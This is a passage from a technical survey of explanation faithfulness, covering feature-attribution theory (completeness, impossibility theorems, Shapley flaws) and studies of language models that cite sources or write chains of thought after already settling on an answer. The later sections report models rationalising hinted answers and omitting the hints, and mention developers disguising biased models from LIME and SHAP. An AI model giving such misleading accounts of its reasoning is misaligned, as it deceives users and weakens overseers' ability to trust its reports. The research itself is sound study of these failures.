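*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a model of the Earth system, makes the most direct check for maps that copy the input. It compares the trained model's attributions with those of models with random weights, and compares both sets with the input. If a random model's map closely matches the input, the resemblance cannot come from anything the model learned.

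## Attributions that must add up to the output

Integrated Gradients can keep the outline of an image whatever the network's weights are, but its scores always have to add up to a number that the network determines. Under this requirement, known as completeness, the scores must sum to the output minus the baseline output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

SHAP meets the same requirement. If it averages over many baselines, the average output takes the place of $f(x')$.

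The total therefore depends on the output by design. If the output rises by 0.1 and the baseline output stays the same, the total must also rise by 0.1. The 2025 definition of inversion treats dependence on the output as a mark against an explanation, which makes every complete method suspect. But completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the features. An approved applicant's SHAP scores add up to 1 at both of the banks described earlier, even though different features get the credit at each bank.

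### Reasons for requiring completeness

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that a method's accounting is comprehensive. They think it matters most when people use the model's output as a number, such as an insurance premium based on a customer's credit features. If the premium is 300 above the baseline, the insurer can tell the customer how much of the 300 each feature accounts for. The mathematics comes from the economics of cost sharing, where participants divide a project's cost according to their demands.

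Completeness also corrects a weakness of gradient maps. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so a gradient map gives the feature a score of 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline $x = 0$. A complete method has to give the feature a score of 1.

Some users want completeness because it keeps the scores on the same scale as the output. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* gives this reason for adding up the SHAP scores within each signal instead of averaging them. Ten readings that score 0.02 each contribute 0.2 to the prediction together, but their average is only 0.02.

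The mathematical case for Integrated Gradients also relies on completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. One of their replacement proofs of uniqueness singles out Integrated Gradients by four conditions, including completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

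*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves two limits on completeness. Completeness needs a baseline, because every feature should score 0 when a model always returns 5, and those scores cannot add up to 5. It also conflicts with a local version of the rule that a feature with no effect scores 0. In the flat function above, the feature has no effect near $x = 2$, so the local rule requires a score of 0, while completeness requires 1.

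### A model with one feature

When a model has only one feature, completeness leaves nothing to divide. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes between the baseline and the input, and with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1 the result is

$$\phi = \int_0^1 f'(x)\,dx = f(1) - f(0)$$

Occlusion and baseline SHAP give the same answer. We can compare a straight line with a function that rises steadily to 3 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls at a constant rate, passing through 1 at $x = 1$.

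| | Straight line | Function with a peak |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.9 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at 1 | 1 | −20 |

On the second function, the climb contributes 3 and the fall contributes −2, so the total is again 1. Integrated Gradients evaluates the slope along the whole path, but its result doesn't show that there was a peak.

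Suppose $x$ is the dose of a drug and $f$ is its predicted benefit. A patient on a dose of 1 would want to know about the peak, because cutting the dose to 0.9 would reduce the benefit slightly in the first case but triple it in the second. The patient couldn't tell which case applies from the attribution of 1, which is compatible with both.

This is about as close as a standard attribution method comes to the inverted explainer that is given only the decision. The score depends on just two outputs, so two models that agree at 0 and 1 get the same explanation however they behave in between. The score is still accurate for the full change from 0 to 1, which raises the output by 1 in both models. It misleads only a reader who takes it to describe the effect of a smaller change.

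### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that this kind of failure also occurs in models with many features. In their setup, the reader of an explanation applies some rule to the attribution to choose between two hypotheses about the model, for instance that a small increase in a feature raises the output or that it lowers it.

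Such a rule has two success rates, one for each hypothesis, and each rate has to hold for every model that fits its hypothesis. The reader of the one-feature explanations sees a score of 1 for both the straight line and the function with a peak. If the rule answers "raises" with probability $p$, it is right about the straight line with probability $p$ and right about the function with a peak with probability $1 - p$. The two rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss or a reader who always gives the same answer.

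The main theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better than this if the class of possible models is moderately rich. For Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP, the one-feature argument extends easily to many features. Let $g$ be the function with a peak minus the straight line. It is 0 at both 0 and 1, reaches 2.1 at 0.9, and has a slope of −21 at 1. Both methods give a score of 0 to any feature that doesn't affect a function's output, so when they explain $g(x_1)$, every other feature scores 0, and by completeness $x_1$ must score 0 too. Adding $g(x_1)$ to any model therefore leaves all its attributions unchanged, by linearity.

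For example, the model $x_1 + x_2$ has attributions of (1, 1) at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The model $x_1 + x_2 + g(x_1)$ has the same attributions, but its slope for $x_1$ is −20 instead of 1.

The richness condition ensures that the possible models include ones whose slope can change between the baseline and the input, which the argument requires. If the model were known to be linear, the slope could be calculated from the attribution, since each score would equal the slope times the distance from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet the condition. The theorem does not cover the expected-output version of SHAP, in which features that correlate with $x_1$ can receive part of the attribution for $g(x_1)$.

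Besides describing local behaviour, attributions are commonly used for recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a person's outcome, and for identifying spurious features by checking whether the model responds to them. The results apply to both uses. The function $g$ shows that a feature can score 0 even when the model responds to it. Its only feature scores 0 at $x = 1$, yet lowering that feature to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 2.1.

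The main theorem is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often attributions mislead people about the models they train in practice. It also does not rule out other methods. The plain gradient can answer some local questions on which SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail. In the one-feature case, the gradient is 1 for the straight line and −20 for the other function, which is what a reader interested in small changes needs to know.

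Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. They report that this approach can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

Direct testing needs more trials when the relevant inputs are rarer. If 1% of nearby inputs would give a person a better outcome, 100 random trials miss all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, while 500 trials miss them all less than 1% of the time. If only one nearby input in 5,000 would give a better outcome, even 20,000 trials have about a 2% chance of missing them all.

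### Choosing a baseline to fit the question

A defender of SHAP or Integrated Gradients can reply that neither method was designed to measure slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients partly because slopes fail on functions that flatten out. A complete attribution compares the input with a baseline, and a user interested in a smaller change can choose a closer baseline. If the baseline in the one-feature case is 0.9 instead of 0, the straight line gets an attribution of 0.1 and the function with a peak gets −2. Dividing each attribution by 0.1, the distance between the input and the baseline, recovers the slopes, 1 and −20.

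This reply works when the reader knows which comparison matters, as a patient deciding between doses of 1 and 0.9 does. It doesn't refute the theorem, because another function could have a second peak between 0.9 and 1, and the new attribution would not reveal it. With several features, the reader also has to choose values for the other features in the comparison.

Sarpong and Commey accept that attributions change with the baseline and say that this is usually correct behaviour. They count it as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that one set of scores is canonical. The changes can be large. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which Integrated Gradients, applied to one model and one input, gave most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline was zero or the average input.

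Standard tests do not help much in choosing a baseline. Deletion tests also need a value to replace the removed features, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects how attribution methods rank on deletion and insertion tests.

### Exact Shapley values for irrelevant features

A second criticism concerns which features get credit, and it applies to exact Shapley values as well as to software estimates of them. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, start from sets of features that are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their current values, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise, it is irrelevant.

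*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model has two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Keeping $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output whatever the value of $x_2$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not.

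Suppose all four inputs are equally likely. The expected output is 0.75 with no information, 1 given $x_1 = 1$, and 1.25 given $x_2 = 1$. The Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1.25) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.25 - 0.75) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$$

The scores add up to 0.25, which is the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.75, as completeness requires. But the feature that guarantees the prediction gets a score of 0, and the full 0.25 goes to a feature that could not have changed the prediction.

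Splitting the scores by baseline makes the reason clearer. Because the features are independent, each feature's SHAP score is the average of its scores from the four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

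The zero for $x_1$ is the average of two opposite effects, and the credit for $x_2$ comes entirely from the comparison with (0, 0), where $x_2$ matters because $x_1$ is also missing. The right baseline for measuring the effect of changing only $x_1$ is (0, 1). It gives scores of −0.5 and 0, correctly reflecting that $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.5 and that $x_2$ plays no part in the comparison.

The disagreement is therefore about what "importance" means. As with credit history in the loan model, the Shapley scores are right about the expected output but wrong as a guide to which feature guarantees this prediction. They are not inverted, however, because they depend on more than the prediction being explained. If the model returned 1.5 at (0, 0) instead of −0.5, its prediction for (1, 1) would still be 1, but the scores would change to −0.25 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

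Similar cases exist for many kinds of model. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that a relevant feature can score 0 while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. In Marques-Silva and Huang's decision tree with four features, the irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proved that this can happen more generally, including in continuous models whose outputs never change abruptly. These results don't establish how common misleading scores are in trained models.

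### Scores based on sufficient sets

The same researchers don't want to abandon Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) blames the flaws solely on the choice of $v(S)$, the value that the formula assigns to a set of features. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with a simpler value:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

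In the two-feature example, every set that contains $x_1$ is sufficient and no other set is, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this definition a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores always add up to 1, whether the model returns 1 or 1,000, so their total no longer depends on the size of the output.

Users lose some information in exchange. The corrected scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output, and they don't reflect the size of its effect. They also wouldn't help the patient choosing a dose, because with only one feature, both the straight line and the function with a peak get a corrected score of 1.

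For models that return numbers, the scores also depend on a tolerance, which is how much the output may change before it counts as a different prediction. In the example, fixing $x_2$ at 1 still allows the output to move from 1 to 1.5. The 2024 paper counts any difference of 0.5 or less as no change. Applied literally, this rule makes $x_2$ sufficient on its own, and each feature then scores ½. The paper's own result, in which only $x_1$ is relevant, requires a tolerance below 0.5. The corrected scores therefore replace the choice of a baseline with the choice of a tolerance, which can also change the scores.

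The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuit, fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, which means that no fast general algorithm is known or expected. Létoffé and colleagues therefore tried a change that needs less computation. They used the SHAP software to explain whether the prediction stays the same, instead of the model's output. They tested this on six small decision trees from earlier work on the flaws, with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of these inputs, and the modified version did so for none. The trees came from a collection of problem cases, so this result doesn't estimate the usual error rate. The modified version also isn't guaranteed to avoid such errors.

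A newer tool, nuSHAP, estimates the fully corrected scores by sampling. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) explains that for complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. This weakens the guarantee. If the sample for the two-feature model contained only (1, 1) and (0, 0), no sampled input would contradict the claim that $x_2 = 1$ guarantees the prediction, and $x_2$ would score ½.

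They compared nuSHAP with SHAP on eleven datasets by measuring how much the two tools' rankings of the top five features overlap, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the results, but the average overlap varies too much across datasets to support that. It was 0.00 for a network that recognises handwritten digits and 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises. A low overlap does not show which tool's ranking is more useful, because nuSHAP scores features by whether they guarantee the prediction and SHAP scores them by how much they change the expected output.

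## Language models that find reasons and sources after answering

The explanations discussed so far score or select input features. A language model can also explain an answer in words, by giving a reason or citing a document. No formula links these explanations to the model's calculation the way completeness links SHAP scores to the output. But experimenters can test more directly whether the answer came before the explanation. They can change the documents between two runs, suggest an answer in advance, or check whether the model's answer was already fixed before it wrote any reasons.

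### Documents that support an answer and documents that produced it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for documents related to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. The model can also answer from memory, because training stored many facts in its weights. If asked for the capital of Germany, it can write "Berlin" without using any document and then cite a retrieved document that contains the same answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and call the behaviour post-rationalisation.

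A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. A reader can't tell whether a correct citation is faithful by reading the document, because a document that says Berlin is the capital of Germany supports that claim whether or not it influenced the model's answer.

Whether a model used a source to answer or found it afterward matters when the source changes. Suppose a hospital replaces a guideline in its database with one that gives a lower dose of a drug. A model that took the dose from the guideline will give the new dose, but one that answered from memory will keep giving the old one, even though its citations looked just as good before the change.

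Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations unfaithful by design. They tested the more promising arrangement, in which the model receives the documents before it answers and adds the citations itself.

### Adding a phrase to another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, on 1,444 questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short cited phrase from an answer, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. For example, the model had named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. When they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage as well as the two it had cited before.

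| Document that received the phrase | New answers that repeated the phrase | Of these, answers that cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The abstract's figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. Command R+ also cited about three documents per statement on average, so it could cite the altered document without dropping the real source.

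The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), adds a check on whether the altered documents could have led the model to its answers. Given only the altered document, the model produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when given documents it had originally cited. Wallat and colleagues had expected a figure near zero for the altered documents. They suggest that the model may have answered from memory or taken the added phrase as a hint.

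The experiment shows that the model often chooses citations by matching words, but it doesn't show that the model's answers come from memory. A model could read the answer in the right article and then cite every document that contains the name it gave. This would still be inversion under the working definition, because the citations depend on the answer's wording and would be the same if the model had found the answer elsewhere. Some of the citations would be right, just as the explainer that credited income for every approval was right at the first bank.

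*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reports similar evidence from inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run into another to see which of them affect the output. The model's citation decisions relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether an answer and a passage mention the same entity.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered document could gain a citation only by replacing an existing one. When the altered document was a supplied passage that the model had not cited, it gained a citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages.

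The researchers also measured, as a control, how often the model cites the document without the added phrase. For the uncited passages this rate is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and so the original answer. The control matters more for documents that the model already cited for another sentence. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited 100% of these documents without the phrase, because the researchers had picked documents that it already cited, and 79% to 90% with the phrase. The high rate with the phrase is therefore not evidence of post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the claim in question, the phrase raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points.

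Training a model to answer correctly did not fix its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None improved detectably, and one did worse by 3.0 points on the web pages. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

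One of Khan and Bhuyan's examples shows why a flagged citation is hard to interpret. The model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When the researchers appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. But the summary already mentioned the Joker and now ended with half of the claim, so a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably treat it as support. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this reading but have not checked how many flagged citations it would explain.

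### Changing the fact in every document

Changing the fact itself is a more direct way to find out where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, typically a year, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They attributed answers containing the false value to the passages and answers containing the original value to the model's memory.

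Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, at 14 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the false year is from the true one.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B, answers from memory | Qwen2.5-14B, answers from memory |
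|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

For some questions, the models seem to follow the passage when the false year is plausible and their memory when it is not. This makes it hard to tell where the original answer came from. If the passage and the model's memory both contain the right year, either is enough to produce the answer. Changing the passage may then leave the answer the same, even if the model originally used the passage. Occlusion misses interchangeable features, such as income and savings, for the same reason.

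Wallat and colleagues allow for this case, saying that a model that cited a document faithfully may answer from memory when the document changes. They left this kind of test to future work because they thought it would require a better understanding of the model's internal process. Abbas and colleagues use a narrower test, which measures how often the model keeps its answer when every passage contradicts it.

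The largest Qwen model also gave an unanticipated response in about a quarter of cases. It reported the false value, gave the value it remembered, and said that the source seemed to be wrong. A reader learns more about the answer's origin from this response than from a citation alone.

Abbas and colleagues also tested the usual automatic check, in which another model judges whether a passage supports a claim. The check did no better than chance at distinguishing answers given from memory from answers based on the passages. They argue that no support check could do better, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for unaltered documents. In their experiment, however, none of the cited passages contained the year given in an answer from memory, so a good checker should have detected the mismatch. The result is therefore better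 evidence that this checker was weak than that no support check could work.

### A calculation worked out backwards

Many language models write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports a case in which a model derived these steps from the answer, even though the steps came first in the text.

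Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5. The model cannot compute that cosine directly. The prompt also said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, the value needed to get 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.

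To see where the 0.8 came from, the researchers built a more readable approximation of the model, in which many internal units stand for recognisable concepts. They traced which units led to the digit 8. The path began with the 4 in the user's suggestion and the 5 that the model was about to multiply by. It went through units associated with dividing by 5 and ended at units that make an 8 more likely.

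The approximation could have been wrong about the original model, so the researchers also suppressed the corresponding signals in Claude itself. Suppressing the signals for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the response away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model consistently wrote steps that led to the new one. They ran the same comparison on the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out. It always found the root of 64 to be 8 and reached the correct answer, whatever the user suggested.

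The written solution presents 0.8 as a reason for the answer 4, but the model had used the 4 to obtain the 0.8. This is a fairly pure case of inversion. The interventions make the evidence for it stronger than the arithmetic alone would.

This single, somewhat artificial example shows that a model can reason backwards from an answer, but not how often models do so. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs and say that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had a clear idea of what they might find, and the tracing did not reveal why the model used the suggestion at all.

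Other researchers have looked for signs of the same behaviour across many questions using probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal signals. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) report that, in several model families, probes can predict before the model writes any reasoning whether it will rationalise an answer hinted at in the prompt. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* found that probes could consistently identify the hinted option from the model's signals at the end of its reasoning. That result is weaker evidence of rationalisation because a model might represent a hint in its prompt without relying on it.

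In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) present evidence that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before they generate the chain of thought, even when there is no hint. If so, the reasoning often comes after the decision, even though it appears before the answer in the text.

### Causal and explanatory faithfulness

An explanation that comes after the decision can still be true. Mayne, Kang and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "faithfulness". An explanation has causal faithfulness if the answer depended on the stated reasoning. It has explanatory faithfulness if it accurately describes how the model reached the answer, whether or not the model needed to write the explanation down.

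Suppose the bank adds a program that prints "approved because income exceeds 50" after each approval. The sentence describes the loan model perfectly, but it has no causal faithfulness because deleting it would not change any decision. Every post-hoc method lacks causal faithfulness by definition. The reason to use one is that it may have explanatory faithfulness.

The cosine example may have the opposite combination. If the model reached its final answer by multiplying the 0.8 it had just written, the answer depended on the stated reasoning, but the explanation would still be misleading because it presents 0.8 as the result of computing a cosine.

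Wallat and colleagues require that the cited document affected the answer, not that the citation did, so their standard is a kind of explanatory faithfulness. A program could meet it by removing each document after the model has answered and citing the ones whose removal changes the answer. Citations added afterwards can therefore be faithful. The problem arises when the program looks only for documents that agree with the answer.

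Mayne and colleagues accept that earlier work suggests explanations are more faithful when the answer depends on them. But they argue that developers cannot rely on this for long, because more capable models will be able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### Tests with misleading cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of verbal explanations in 2023. The experimenter adds a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks it is the answer. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the cue in its explanation, the explanation counts as unfaithful. The test found many such cases, and later studies built on it.

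Models trained to reason at length still leave out influences on their answers when they explain them. In an experiment described in *Reasoning for No Reason*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and another such model hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their chains of thought often didn't mention them. How often a model mentions a hint can also depend heavily on the kind of hint, so a single faithfulness rate for a model is not very informative. Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

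*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the cue test overstates unfaithfulness and that chains of thought can be reliable when researchers use more suitable tools. An explanation that leaves out a cue can still give other reasons that affected the answer. If a model rates two options almost equally, for example, a professor's opinion may decide between them, but the reasons the model gives for the chosen option may also have counted. The explanation is then incomplete, but the model may not have invented it to fit the answer.

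The test also works only if the cue changes the model's answer. If the model ignores the cue, the test gives no evidence about whether its explanations are faithful. According to Mayne and colleagues, the most advanced models are no longer misled by these cues as older ones were. They say that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore them reliably and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

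A related test inserts a random word into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions the word when it has changed the model's answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. They therefore measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that had no effect:

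$$\phi = \mathrm{corr}(M, I)$$

$M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word, and $I$ is 1 if the word changed the model's answer. The made-up counts below show the difference for 1,000 inserted words, 100 of which changed the answer.

| Type of explanation | Mentions of the 100 influential words | Mentions of the other 900 words | Score on the older test | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
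| Repeats nearly everything | 90 | 810 | 90% | 0 |
| Selective | 40 | 90 | 40% | 0.27 |

The explanation that repeats nearly everything wins on the older test, although a reader can't use it to tell which words mattered.

Siegel and colleagues applied their measure to 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models consistently gave more faithful explanations. Training to follow instructions made no clear difference, and the apparent gains and losses often came from longer or shorter explanations. The measure is rough because an explanation can mention a word without giving it as a reason.

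### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Mayne and colleagues replaced cues with a test that does not depend on misleading the model. They asked whether an observer who reads a model's explanation can better predict its answer to a related question. For example, if a model used in hiring says that it ignores gender, the observer should expect the same decision for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender. The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

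$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A$ is the observer's accuracy with or without the explanation. An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of one third.

One study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of related questions about health, business and ethics, with five other language models as the observers. Explanations improved the observers' predictions for every model, so they contain useful information, but they removed at most a third of the errors.

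Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one by someone who knew only the question and the answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. This comes close to the test the loan example called for, which keeps the output fixed and changes the model. The models' own explanations were consistently more useful, even when the other model was stronger. If explanations depended only on the question and the answer, a model's own explanation should have no advantage over one from an equally capable model.

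This is good evidence that the explanations are not wholly inverted, but it does not show that they describe how the model reached individual answers. Mayne and colleagues note that a model may have learned facts about itself during training. A model that generally favours caution could cite that tendency to explain any cautious answer, and the explanation would often help an observer even if something else had caused that answer.

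Some explanations also made the predictions worse. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation for its choice was that it does not take active measures that cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose such a measure, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

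## How inversion differs from ordinary explanation error

Inversion is a systematic dependence of an explanation on the model's output that remains however exactly the explainer calculates its scores. A misleading explanation, such as the one GPT-5.2 gave for its moral choice, is not necessarily inverted. Attributions can also go wrong because of random sampling, a surrogate that fits badly, probe inputs unlike the training data, or a method that describes the data when the reader wanted to know about the model. None of these errors requires the explainer to work backwards from the output.

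### Noise, poor fits and unfamiliar inputs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different scores. *Green LIME* (2025), a paper on choosing those copies more efficiently, calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured it on a random forest that predicts income from US census data. Between repeated runs, the median rank correlation of the feature scores was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores by sampling.

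SHAP can be much less stable than that. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times, each time drawing a new sample of 100 background rows to fill in absent features. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs, and in 32.0% with a better sampling method. On two smaller datasets, the top-ranked feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. Small random changes can reorder features whose scores are nearly equal.

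Exact calculation removes this noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports zero variance over ten runs of TreeSHAP, which calculates SHAP scores for decision trees without sampling, compared with 0.007 for KernelSHAP. But a more stable result is not always more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the background rows with a summary of clusters, the runs agreed much better. On the large credit dataset, though, the top three features differed from the full-background results by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The summary had changed the population that SHAP compared each applicant with.

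More samples don't fix a surrogate that has the wrong shape. Suppose LIME explains the approval of an applicant who earns 60 by fitting a straight line to the loan model's outputs for incomes spread evenly from 40 to 80. Even with unlimited samples, the best line rises by 0.028 per unit of income and accounts for 56% of the variation in the output. It predicts that a pay cut from 60 to 55 would lower the output by 0.14, but the output doesn't change until income falls to 50.

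Fits this poor also occur in practice. In Patel's experiment, LIME's surrogates accounted for a median of 54.5% of the variation in the forest's outputs, and 20.3% of the surrogates accounted for less than half. The fit also depends on how widely LIME samples and how much weight it gives to nearby copies. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME can miss variables that matter locally.

Occlusion, LIME and baseline SHAP can also test a model on inputs that no real case resembles, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. Training doesn't prepare the model for such inputs, so its response may not be sensible, and an exact score can correctly report a response that matters to no actual applicant. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this to make LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model.

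### Four checks on the loan model

The loan model approves applicants with incomes above 50 and ignores credit history. The inverted explainer gives credit history an attribution of +1 for every approval and −1 for every refusal. One approved applicant has an income of 60 and a good credit history.

Computing the scores more exactly can rule out noise, but little else. The inverted explainer uses a fixed rule with no sampling, so its score stays at +1 however much computing power the bank uses. The version of SHAP that uses expected outputs also gives history a score of 0.225 when calculated exactly.

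If we change only the cited feature, making the applicant's history bad, the model still approves her, so the inverted score is wrong about the model. The 0.225 score fails in the same way. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a related check, which counts how often changing the top-scoring feature moves the prediction more than changing the lowest-scoring one.

**Hold the cited feature fixed and change the output through another feature.** If income falls from 60 to 45 and history stays good, approval becomes refusal. The inverted score for history turns from +1 to −1, although nothing about her history has changed. Exact occlusion gives history 0 both times. With expected outputs, SHAP gives it

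$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) = 0.225$$

at the lower income, the same as before, while the score for income falls from 0.275 to −0.725. This check therefore separates the inverted explainer from a method that describes the data, which the previous check could not do.

It is not enough on its own, however, because a feature's effect can depend on other features. For $f = x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives $x_1$ a score of 1 at the input (1, 1) and −1 at (1, −1). The score changes sign with the output while $x_1$ stays fixed, as the inverted score for history did. Here the change is correct, because setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1 in the first case and raises it by 1 in the second.

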